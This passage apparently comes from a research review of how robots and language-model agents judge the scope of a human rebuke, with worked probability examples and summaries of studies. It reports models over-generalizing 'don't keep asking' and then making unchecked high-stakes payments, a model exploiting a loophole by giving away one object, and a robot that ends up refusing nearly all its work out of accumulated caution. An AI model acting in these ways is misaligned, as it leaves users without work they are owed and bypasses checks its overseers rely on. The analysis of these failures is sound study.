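Ana would object to coffee over her laptop whether or not anyone else thought it wrong, so the robot can't easily tell from her objection whether it reflects a norm or only her preference. An objection from a visitor who has nothing to lose is better evidence of a norm. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

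Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 50% to a preference, 30% to a norm and 20% to a one-off order. Ana would be 80% likely to object in all three cases, so her rebuke leaves these probabilities unchanged. The robot then makes the same mistake in front of a visitor who didn't hear her, and he objects too. He would be 40% likely to object if there is a norm, since many people keep quiet in someone else's home, but only 5% likely if Ana has a preference or gave a one-off order, because he has no way of knowing about it.

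| Evidence so far | Norm | Preference | One-off order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana objects | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| A visitor who didn't hear her also objects | 77% | 16% | 6% |
| The visitor heard Ana and then objects | 41% | 42% | 17% |

The last row uses a probability of 0.25 that the visitor, having heard Ana, would object even if she had only a preference or had given a one-off order, because he might be helping her enforce it. His objection is then very weak evidence for a norm over a preference. If a second visitor also objected without having heard Ana or the first visitor, the probability of a norm in the middle row would rise to about 96%. But several people who live together may share a house rule, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a norm that holds elsewhere.

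A visitor with no laptop to protect may still gain from rebuking the robot. Radkani and Saxe cite studies in which people thought better of third parties who punished wrongdoing, although in other studies people thought worse of them. A visitor might therefore rebuke the robot partly to look considerate, but this would only work if others were likely to agree that the robot was doing something wrong.

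Another clue is who the act could harm. A norm becomes a better explanation of the rebuke when the act endangers people other than the speaker. Ana may accept the risk of carrying her own coffee across her laptop, since a spill would mostly harm her, but she can't accept that risk for a colleague whose work is on the same machine. Radkani and Saxe did not test this argument, because they varied how much harm an act did, not whether the person at risk could accept it.

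A harmless act can still break a norm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, treat it as established that norms are largely arbitrary, since different societies follow opposite ones that work equally well. If several people object to something that seems harmless, the robot should suspect a custom it hasn't learned yet.

### Combining what people say

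Over time, the robot may hear contradictory statements about the same act. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, combine such statements using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of weighing evidence that lets a reasoner leave part of its belief uncommitted. Their system considers three verdicts on a behaviour: obligatory, optional and impermissible. Each statement assigns a "mass" of 0.9 to one verdict and leaves 0.1 spread over the whole set, to represent incomplete trust. If m₁ and m₂ are the masses from two statements, the combined mass for a set of verdicts C is

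m(C) = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) / (1 − K), summed over all A and B whose overlap is C

K is the total mass of the pairs that contradict each other. The formula discards this mass and rescales the rest, which gives an interval for each verdict. The lower end, "belief", is the mass that supports the verdict, and the upper end, "plausibility", is the mass that doesn't contradict it.

Olson and Forbus illustrate the method with five remarks about eating on a bus. For each remark, the table shows the result of then applying their rule to the claim that eating is permissible, meaning either obligatory or optional.

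| Speaker and remark | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bus driver: "You may eat on the bus" | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Friend: "You should not eat on the bus" | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Another friend: "Do not eat on the bus" | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Stranger: "You should eat on the bus" | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Sign: "You can eat on the bus" | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The final interval is very narrow even though the sources contradict one another, because its width depends mainly on the amount of evidence. A robot would therefore be wrong to treat a narrow interval as a sign of agreement. By the end, K is about 0.998, so the rule has discarded almost all of the mass. The bus driver's evidence gets no more weight than the stranger's, although the driver presumably knows the rules of the bus.

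The method would also mistake Ana's preference for a norm. It treats every "do not" as a claim that something is impermissible. If Ana said "Do not carry drinks over the laptop", the interval for "impermissible" would run from 0.9 to 1. Olson and Forbus count a verdict as believed if the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9, so one sentence from one person would be enough for the robot to believe it. If she said it again the next day, belief would rise to 0.99, although the robot would have learned nothing about anyone else's opinion.

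Smaller masses would help. If the robot assigned 0.3 to "impermissible" when Ana spoke about her own laptop and 0.6 when a visitor spoke, the combined belief would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. Olson and Forbus mention distinguishing reliable from unreliable sources as an advantage of the theory, but their system gives every speaker equal weight. The system would also need a way to represent "Ana dislikes this", which none of its three verdicts expresses.

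The theory can also represent evidence that rules out only one verdict. Olson and Forbus imagine a child who sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor without anyone objecting. The watching child can't tell whether throwing shells is obligatory or optional, so the mass should go to that pair of verdicts. A robot could treat silence the same way, assigning a small mass if people weren't watching.

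Their system keeps a separate record of how often people do something. This matters because people readily infer what a group's members should do from what the group does, and *So it is, so it shall be* (Roberts, Gelman and Ho, 2016) reports that children do so too. Suppose Ana's colleagues all carry coffee over their keyboards. The robot should record that the behaviour is common but not infer that it is acceptable, since behaviour such as cheating can be common and still be unacceptable.

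Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that stated a norm or a frequency and 135 that stated neither. It recognised all 100 and wrongly accepted four of the other 135. After training, it correctly answered all 94 questions about what the sentences had taught it. These results show that it can read and store such sentences, but not that it can learn from a rebuke such as "don't do that", which names neither the behaviour nor the context.

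*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) studied how people teach norms to a simulated robot. They naturally mixed instructions about how to act with judgments of what the robot had done, and the mix depended on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. Ana's choice of a bare rebuke may therefore reflect what she thinks the robot knows. If she explains rules to robots she takes for beginners and merely rebukes those she considers competent, "don't do that" is probably a reminder of something she expects any competent helper to know, which would favour a norm over a private preference. However, that pattern is a guess, and Ana may simply have been too busy to explain.

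The study also presents an algorithm that learns from both kinds of teaching. It represents a set of norms as a reward function and searches for one that would make the robot behave as the teacher intends. In a simple navigation task, the robot learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of judging how it moved through each room. Similarly, telling Ana's robot "not over the laptop" would teach it more than objecting to each path it tried.

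### Whom the ban binds

Ana's ban might apply to this robot, all robots, all helpers including a human cleaner, or everyone. The robot has to obey it in every case, so it can often leave the question open. But the answer matters if the robot shares what it has learned with other robots, or if a guest asks it where he may put his drink. The ownership robot described earlier avoids the question because its norms cover only its own actions.

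The people who hold a norm needn't be the ones it binds. A household could expect its robot never to carry drinks over a laptop, even if its members do so every day. In the formal definition given at the start, the agent's role therefore belongs to the context, C, not to the community, S.

Leibo and colleagues propose that people decide how to act by working out what someone in their role would do in the circumstances. A judge, for example, may do things that a litigant may not. People also have several roles at once, such as parent and colleague, and the situation determines which one matters. A household robot has no settled roles. Ana might think of it as an appliance one moment and a member of staff the next, and each view suggests a different class for her ban to cover.

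The reason behind the ban can help show whom it binds. If Ana thinks that this robot has an unsteady grip, a steadier robot may be allowed to carry the mug. If she thinks that anyone can stumble, her ban should also cover the cleaner and the visitor.

How she reacts to others is another source of evidence. Suppose the robot starts out thinking all four classes equally likely, and then sees the cleaner carry coffee over the laptop while Ana watches and says nothing. If she would let a violation pass with probability 0.3, "all helpers" and "everyone" each fall from 25% to about 12%. But people may be politer to a cleaner than to a machine. If she would keep quiet with probability 0.8 even when the cleaner broke her rule, the two classes fall only to about 22%. The robot shouldn't conclude that its own rule is peculiar to robots just because nobody scolds the cleaner. (Ana's own coffee is even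 weaker evidence, because she may be willing to take a risk with her laptop that she wouldn't let others take.)

There is little direct evidence about whom people think a norm binds when they correct a robot. The experiments on pronouns and punishment concerned rules for people, and the study with the simulated robot examined only how people teach norms. In a more useful experiment, people would correct a robot in a home or office and then say whether they would object if another robot, a cleaner or a guest did the same thing. The experiment could also compare "don't do that" with "we don't do that" and "*you* don't do that".

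### What onlookers learn

People and machines other than its target can also learn from a rebuke. The participants in Radkani and Saxe's experiment were all onlookers, yet they learned about both the act and the authority. Leibo and colleagues count frowns and gossip, as well as imprisonment, among the sanctions that maintain norms. A second robot in the room could therefore learn from Ana's rebuke without carrying a mug over her laptop itself.

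A second robot would also have to decide whether the ban applied to it, and it might have missed what happened before Ana spoke. If the first robot had been told an hour earlier to leave her mug alone, Ana might have been objecting to its disobedience.

Onlookers who comply with a rebuke can make agreement with it look stronger than it is. Suppose the visitor hears Ana and from then on carries his own coffee around her laptop. The robot might conclude that he already accepted a norm, when he was only deferring to her. If it then tells a third robot that two people follow the rule, one person's objection will seem to come from three sources. To prevent this, each robot should record who heard whom, and pass on the original rebuke instead of its own conclusion.

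Leibo and colleagues say that their theory mainly concerns norms among strangers, and that other theories may suit friends, co-workers and families better. So it may fit the visitor better than Ana, who can develop understandings with her robot that nobody outside the house shares. They also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state precisely, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in a conversation. People often enforce an implicit norm without being able to explain it, so "Is that a norm or a preference?" would be a poor question to ask Ana, even if she had time to answer it. She could more easily say whether the robot may carry coffee over the visitor's laptop if he doesn't mind, and whether she would object if the visitor carried coffee over hers.

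## Comparing scoping rules and their errors

Ana's robot could infer several rules from her rebuke, depending on its method. To evaluate a method, researchers have to test it on cases the speaker meant to forbid and on cases she didn't, and report both error rates. Neither rate is very informative on its own, because a robot could avoid over-generalizing by ignoring every rebuke, or avoid under-generalizing by never acting again.

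### An early test of both errors

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured both errors in a language model given feedback in plain sentences, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss. They wrote half of the 100 pieces of feedback themselves and used GPT-4 to generate the rest. Each piece applied only in some contexts.

One piece of feedback asked for code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions. The researchers tested the model on three kinds of request. In-scope requests, such as how to write a queue in Python, should get only code. Near-scope requests, such as a question about good C++ libraries, look similar but should get a normal answer. Out-of-scope requests, such as when the Haitian revolution began, have nothing to do with the feedback. The near-scope requests are the most informative because they are the easiest to mistake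 for in-scope ones. After a rebuke about coffee, Ana's robot would probably still water the plants, but it might well stop clearing empty mugs.

Each test compared the model's new answer with its original one. For in-scope requests, the score S_in runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the new answer follows the feedback better. For the other requests any change is unwanted, so S_out is the average size of the change in either direction. The overall score is

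S = (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2

| Method | In-scope improvement | Unwanted change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Train on answers revised to follow the feedback | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus unchanged answers to other requests | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
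| Train to prefer revised answers to the originals | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

A model that ignored the feedback would score 0.5, because none of its answers would change. Putting the feedback in the prompt raised the score by less than 0.09, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply it only where relevant. Training the model to prefer revised answers produced a score below 0.5. That training used only requests that the feedback applied to, so the model had no examples of when to leave its answers unchanged. A robot that learns from a single rebuke also has no examples of when the rule doesn't apply.

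C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues propose, supplies the missing cases artificially. GPT-4 reads the feedback, lists categories of request where it might apply, and writes in-scope and near-scope requests for each category. The out-of-scope requests come from an existing collection. The model answers all of them as it normally would, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimizes

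L = L_prefer(in-scope) + λ₁ L_copy(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_copy(near-scope)

The first term falls as the model favours its revised answers more strongly over its original ones. The other two fall as it reproduces its original answers to requests outside the scope, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two terms. Compared with the plain prompt, C3PO cut unwanted change by 70% but lost about a sixth of the in-scope improvement.

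These scores have a weakness that matters for Ana. The in-scope and near-scope test requests came from the same GPT-4 procedure as the training requests, so the scores measure how well the model learned GPT-4's idea of the scope. If GPT-4 misread a rebuke about a grandmother's mug as being about spills, C3PO would teach the model the wrong boundary, and the model could still score well. The feedback also tended to specify when it applied, as in "when drafting emails to my boss", which "don't do that" doesn't do.

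### What newer models do

Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, but they still apply what people tell them too widely. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a stored profile of a user who liked, for example, jokes, emojis and a silly nickname, then had them write on the user's behalf to people such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Some preferences, such as bold type, suited the letter, while others did not. The share of unsuitable preferences that a model applied, called the misapplication rate, measures over-generalization, and the share of suitable preferences that it left out measures under-generalization.

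| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences left out | Applied, with a stricter prompt | Left out, with a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 12% | 41% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 13% | 22% | 13% |

A test that checked only whether these four models followed suitable preferences would have scored them almost equally. The stricter prompt, which told them to use preferences only where appropriate, helped a lot, especially with Gemini, and had little downside.

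Letting models reason at length before answering increased both suitable and unsuitable uses of preferences. Under the stricter prompt, however, the reasoning version of one model that Yoon and colleagues examined did better on both measures. Extra reasoning seems to help if the model uses it to decide whether a preference applies. Otherwise, it may just make the model follow preferences more thoroughly. Error rates on everyday requests are probably higher, because the researchers kept only cases on which three annotators agreed.

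*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested still newer models with pairs of situations. In both situations of one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. He can afford it in the first, but in the second his wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 got both situations right when it chose from four ready-made replies, but when it wrote its own reply to the second, it told him to skip the urn and buy coffee elsewhere later.

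This gap between choosing and writing appeared throughout the 1,227 pairs. Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations in 66% of pairs, but wrote answers that suited both in only 9%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58% and 18%. When writing freely, each of the eight models used the preference in both situations in at least 71% of pairs. A stricter prompt raised the share of pairs in which Astra's written answers suited both situations from 18% to 27%.

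Lu and colleagues warn that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable, and they excluded written answers that offered one option for each situation. Still, the gap between them is a reason to test Ana's robot by watching it clear a desk, because its answers to questions about which acts she would mind could make it look much better than it is.

### When the rebuke is about asking

Of these studies, *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) examines the situation closest to a rebuke, in which a user objects to an agent's questions. Language models did 20 routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time a model asked for confirmation, the user answered with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The model then wrote a note for later sessions.

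Across five Claude models, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. On a five-level scale of scope, a judge rated 93% of 599 notes broader than what the user had said, by about two levels on average. The models then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, where asking or checking would have revealed a problem, such as a payment to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking in 35% to 81% of cases when they had the notes, depending on the model and the kind of task, and in less than 1% when they didn't.

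Liang and colleagues distinguish two points where the scope of a lesson can widen. sc(H) is the set of situations in which the lesson of the original exchange H is warranted, and sc(m) is the set that the stored memory m covers. The agent makes a writing error if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), and a reading error if it applies m to a situation outside both sets. For example, Ana's robot makes a writing error if it stores "never carry drinks" after her rebuke. If it stores her exact words and the scene, but later refuses to move her notebook because of them, it may be making a reading error.

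To tell the two apart, the researchers gave some models the raw transcript of the exchange, which cannot be broader than the exchange itself. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted without checking in 10% to 60% of cases. Notes usually made this worse. It would therefore help Ana's robot to keep a record of what she said and what it was doing at the time, though this won't prevent every error. Reading its notes won't reveal every error either, because the breadth of a note did not reliably predict how often a model acted unsafely.

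In another experiment, users complained that somebody's reassurance had let their mistakes go uncaught. Opus 4.7's notes on these complaints led it to claim flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to bring out harm and tested mostly one family of models, so these percentages don't predict how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

Learned rules can also be too narrow. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes both overly broad and overly narrow rules in an agent's notes on simulated science tasks. One note recommended a lighter or an oven for changing a substance's state, although some of those tasks required cooling. Other notes tied a lesson to particular objects or procedures, so the agent could rarely reuse it.

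All these error rates depend on somebody knowing the right scope. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) audits tests in which AI agents must follow an airline's or a shop's written policy. It lists 17 places where the policy allowed more than one reading, so the test could penalize an agent for a defensible choice. A test of Ana's robot would need her verdict on each case. Where she hasn't decided, as with the sealed flask, neither answer should count as an error.

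### Keeping the words and defeating the purpose

A learner can also miss forbidden cases deliberately. Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied loopholes, in which people comply with the words of a request but defeat its purpose. In one of their stories, somebody asks an office worker to put "some paper" in the printer. The worker could fill the printer, refuse, or add a single sheet, which is technically some paper.

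*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) draws on this research to list four requirements for exploiting a loophole. The person must have a goal of their own, work out the other person's goal, see that the two conflict, and notice that the wording allows more than one reading. Finding a loophole therefore takes a good understanding of the request. Children also exploit loopholes, and people who do so generally know that others will view it less favorably than compliance.

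Choi and colleagues tested language models on the 36 stories and added tests of their own. In one, they told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered that the user wanted more than one. Other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually gave more. These models are now old, and the instructions gave them the conflicting goal, so the result shows that some models can exploit a loophole when given a reason to.

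A bare rebuke leaves a lot of room for this, because almost any other act complies with "don't do that". If the robot's reward depended mainly on clearing the desk quickly, it could pour Ana's coffee into a glass and carry the glass over her laptop. Checked against a list of in-scope cases, this would count as ordinary under-generalization. But while another example helps a robot that misunderstood Ana, a robot that knows what she meant needs a different reward. Asking the robot beforehand whether Ana would object, as Choi and colleagues did with their models, helps distinguish these two cases.

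### Five heuristics at one desk

The heuristics from earlier sections make different errors, and a small example shows how. It is an illustration with invented cases, not an experiment. Suppose Ana's rebuke came from one of two rules: "no liquids over electronics" or "leave Ana's things alone while she works". Both forbid what the robot did. The robot now considers four new acts:

- carrying a guest's glass of water over the guest's tablet
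- moving Ana's notebook while she works, with no electronics below it
- carrying a colleague's empty mug over Ana's laptop
- carrying Ana's half-full mug over her laptop while she is out

Each heuristic needs an assumption. The narrowest reading forbids only repeating the original act while Ana is at work. The widest reading forbids carrying anything, and Ana hasn't granted any exceptions yet. The most-changed feature is nearness to the laptop, so the robot keeps everything away from the laptop. The language model outputs a guess that Ana is worried about spills on anyone's electronics. The robot that treats silence as permission starts with the widest reading but exempts colleagues' empty mugs, because Ana has often watched it carry them over her laptop without objecting.

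| | Water over tablet | Ana's notebook | Colleague's empty mug | Ana's mug, Ana out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True rule: no liquids over electronics* | forbidden | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| *True rule: leave Ana's things alone while she works* | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Narrowest reading | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Widest reading, no exceptions yet | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
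| Most-changed feature | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Reason from a language model | forbidden | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Narrowing by silence | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

The next table counts the errors. A "miss" is an act the robot wrongly allows, and a "false ban" is one it wrongly forbids.

| | If the rule is about liquids | If the rule is about Ana's things |
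|---|---|---|
| Narrowest reading | 2 misses | 1 miss |
| Widest reading, no exceptions yet | 2 false bans | 3 false bans |
| Most-changed feature | 1 miss, 1 false ban | 1 miss, 2 false bans |
| Reason from a language model | no errors | 1 miss, 2 false bans |
| Narrowing by silence | 1 false ban | 2 false bans |

The language model's reason produces no errors under one rule and ties for the most errors under the other. Any method that commits to a single explanation runs this risk, including FLEX and GIFT, which edit features or match objects based on one guess. The one-feature rule does badly in both columns because nearness to a laptop was only a stand-in for what Ana cared about.

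The widest reading, which does poorly at first, can improve quickly once Ana grants an exception. Suppose she tells the robot that the colleague's empty mug is fine. That mug differs from hers in two ways, so the robot could exempt things that hold no liquid or things that aren't hers. If her rule is about liquids, the first exemption removes every error. If her rule is about her things, the second leaves one error, because the robot still wrongly refuses to move her mug while she is out. With the wrong exemption, the robot makes two errors under the liquid rule and three under the rule about her things.

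Narrowing by silence has no misses here, but this assumes Ana was paying attention. If she had been on the phone while the robot moved her notebook last week, the robot would have exempted notebooks and would miss a violation under the second rule. The totals also depend on which cases are tested. Adding her stapler and pens would make a mistake about the second rule look much worse.

### When to obey the wider reading

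Counting errors treats a notebook left on a desk as equal to a flooded tablet. A better rule for the robot takes the cost of each error into account. Let p be the probability that a wider reading of the rebuke is right and forbids the act in question. C_restraint is the cost of holding back when the act was fine, and C_violation is the average cost of doing it when it was forbidden. Holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_restraint, and going ahead has an expected cost of p × C_violation. The robot should obey the wider reading when the second is larger, which means when

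p > C_restraint / (C_restraint + C_violation)

If it costs Ana 1 to have a glass left where it was and 20 to have water carried over electronics against her wishes, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. (A forbidden crossing doesn't usually end in a spill, so the 20 is an average over many harmless crossings and a few expensive ones.)

With a threshold this low, the robot's behavior depends heavily on its assumptions about evidence. In the earlier example with three rules about mugs and glasses, the widest rule had a probability of about 4% with the size principle and one third without it. The robot would carry a guest's glass over Ana's laptop in the first case and hold back in the second.

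The same penalties apply to the grid, with 2 for moving a notebook that Ana wanted left alone. If the rule is 90% likely to be about liquids, the expected total over the four cases is 0.4 for the language model's reason, 1.1 for narrowing by silence, 2.1 for the widest reading, 19.3 for the most-changed feature and 36.2 for the narrowest reading. The narrowest reading, the language model's reason and narrowing by silence have different totals even though each makes three errors across the two columns. The language model's reason has a lower expected total than narrowing by silence as long as the liquid rule is more than two thirds likely.

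A model should weigh the harm each error would do in the new situation, not in the one where the person spoke. The models that Liang and colleagues tested learned "don't ask" from chores whose stakes a judge rated at a median of 2 out of 10, and applied it to tasks rated at a median of 9. When somebody objects to a question, the wide reading is the riskier one, because it permits the model to act without asking in more cases. Suppose a model is 99% sure that this permission covers a large payment, and that a needless question would do 1 unit of harm and an unauthorized payment 1,000. It should still ask, since a 1% chance that the payment is forbidden is well above the threshold of 1/1,001. Higher stakes are a reason to read a ban more widely and a permission more narrowly.

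### How caution adds up

A robot can make each of these decisions sensibly and still end up doing almost nothing. Suppose it faces 100 acts, five of each of 20 kinds, and each kind has a 6% chance of being forbidden. That is above the threshold, so the robot refuses all 100. Doing them all would have an expected loss of 120, and refusing them all has an expected loss of 94. Refusing therefore reduces Ana's expected loss by 26 units, but it leaves her desk untouched.

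More rebukes make this worse. If each rebuke leaves open a wider reading that rules out a tenth of what the robot would still do, it will do only 35% of its original work after ten rebukes and 12% after twenty. The robot also loses the chance to learn from Ana's silence.

Some memory systems for language models can make an overly broad restriction permanent. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) presents DiscernMem, which attaches conditions to an agent's learned rules, including when to avoid using them. The system only adds such conditions, and they override a rule's measured effect. The paper acknowledges that later successes therefore can't overturn an avoidance condition that is too broad.

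Part of the problem is that C_restraint stays at 1 when it should rise as work piles up. Leaving one glass on a table matters little, but Ana will switch off a robot that leaves everything. If each further refusal carries a penalty of 5 once the work has piled up, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, and the robot starts clearing things again. Less disruptive forms of restraint also help. Carrying the glass around the tablet might carry a penalty of only 0.1, because the glass still reaches the kitchen. When such a detour exists, the robot can respect even very unlikely rules.

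### Questions and provisional rules

The robot can also ask Ana. Suppose a question causes her a loss of 0.5 and she always answers correctly. For a single act, asking is better than going ahead if p is above 2.5%, and better than holding back if p is below 50%. At 6%, the expected loss is 0.5 for asking, 1.2 for going ahead and 0.94 for holding back. An answer is more useful if it covers later acts of the same kind, so the robot should save its questions for kinds of act that come up often.

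The robot could also announce an act and pause before the risky part, as the robot Nexi announced its next movement. If Ana objects, she has lost a moment's attention, which counts as a loss of 1. If she says nothing, the robot goes ahead. Suppose she would object to 70% of forbidden acts. Her silence then lowers the probability that this kind of act is forbidden from 6% to 1.9%, which is below the threshold. The table compares the policies over the 100 acts, assuming that if she misses the first forbidden act of a kind, she misses the rest.

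| Policy | Expected cost | Acts done, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything | 120 | 100 |
| Refuse everything | 94 | 0 |
| Announce the first act of each kind | 37 | 96 |
| Ask once about each kind | 10 | 94 |

Asking is clearly the best option with these numbers. It would still be better than refusing everything if the burden on Ana were 4 units per question instead of 0.5. How well announcing works depends on whether she is listening. If she would object to only 10% of forbidden acts, the total for announcing would rise to about 108, and the robot would do better to refuse everything.

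Twenty questions is also a lot for someone who is trying to work, and users in *The Memory Trap* told an agent to stop after just one. A robot that asks too often may be rebuked for asking and over-generalize that rebuke too. It could instead wait until Ana closes her laptop, then ask about the two or three kinds of act whose refusal causes her the most trouble. Yoon and colleagues point out that checking with the user doesn't help agents that have to act when nobody is there. When Ana is out, the robot has to hold back or find a workaround.

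Between questions, the robot can obey the wider reading as a provisional rule and mark it as unconfirmed. It should record Ana's words and the scene, and keep what she objected to separate from what it inferred. If the robot then announces an act that the rule would forbid and Ana doesn't object, the rule becomes less probable. If she objects again, it becomes more probable.

*Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) finds that methods for learning from verbal feedback focus heavily on extracting rules and do too little to manage them afterwards. It cites a test in which human-curated skill instructions raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions the agents wrote themselves lowered those rates by 1.3 points on average.

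Where the robot stores the rule affects how easily Ana can change it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback that affects a single episode, feedback kept in memory for later episodes, and feedback trained into a model's weights. A provisional rule belongs in memory, where Ana can remove it with one sentence. C3PO trains the rule into the model, though in a small separate set of weights. Stephan and colleagues combined two such sets at a time with almost no loss, but a household would need far more than two.

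A simpler design would let unconfirmed rules expire after, say, a month. That would stop them from piling up, but if the robot never carried anything over a tablet during that month, it would have learned nothing about whether Ana minds. The water would still be as likely to upset her as on the day she spoke, so the robot should use the expiry date as a reminder to ask.
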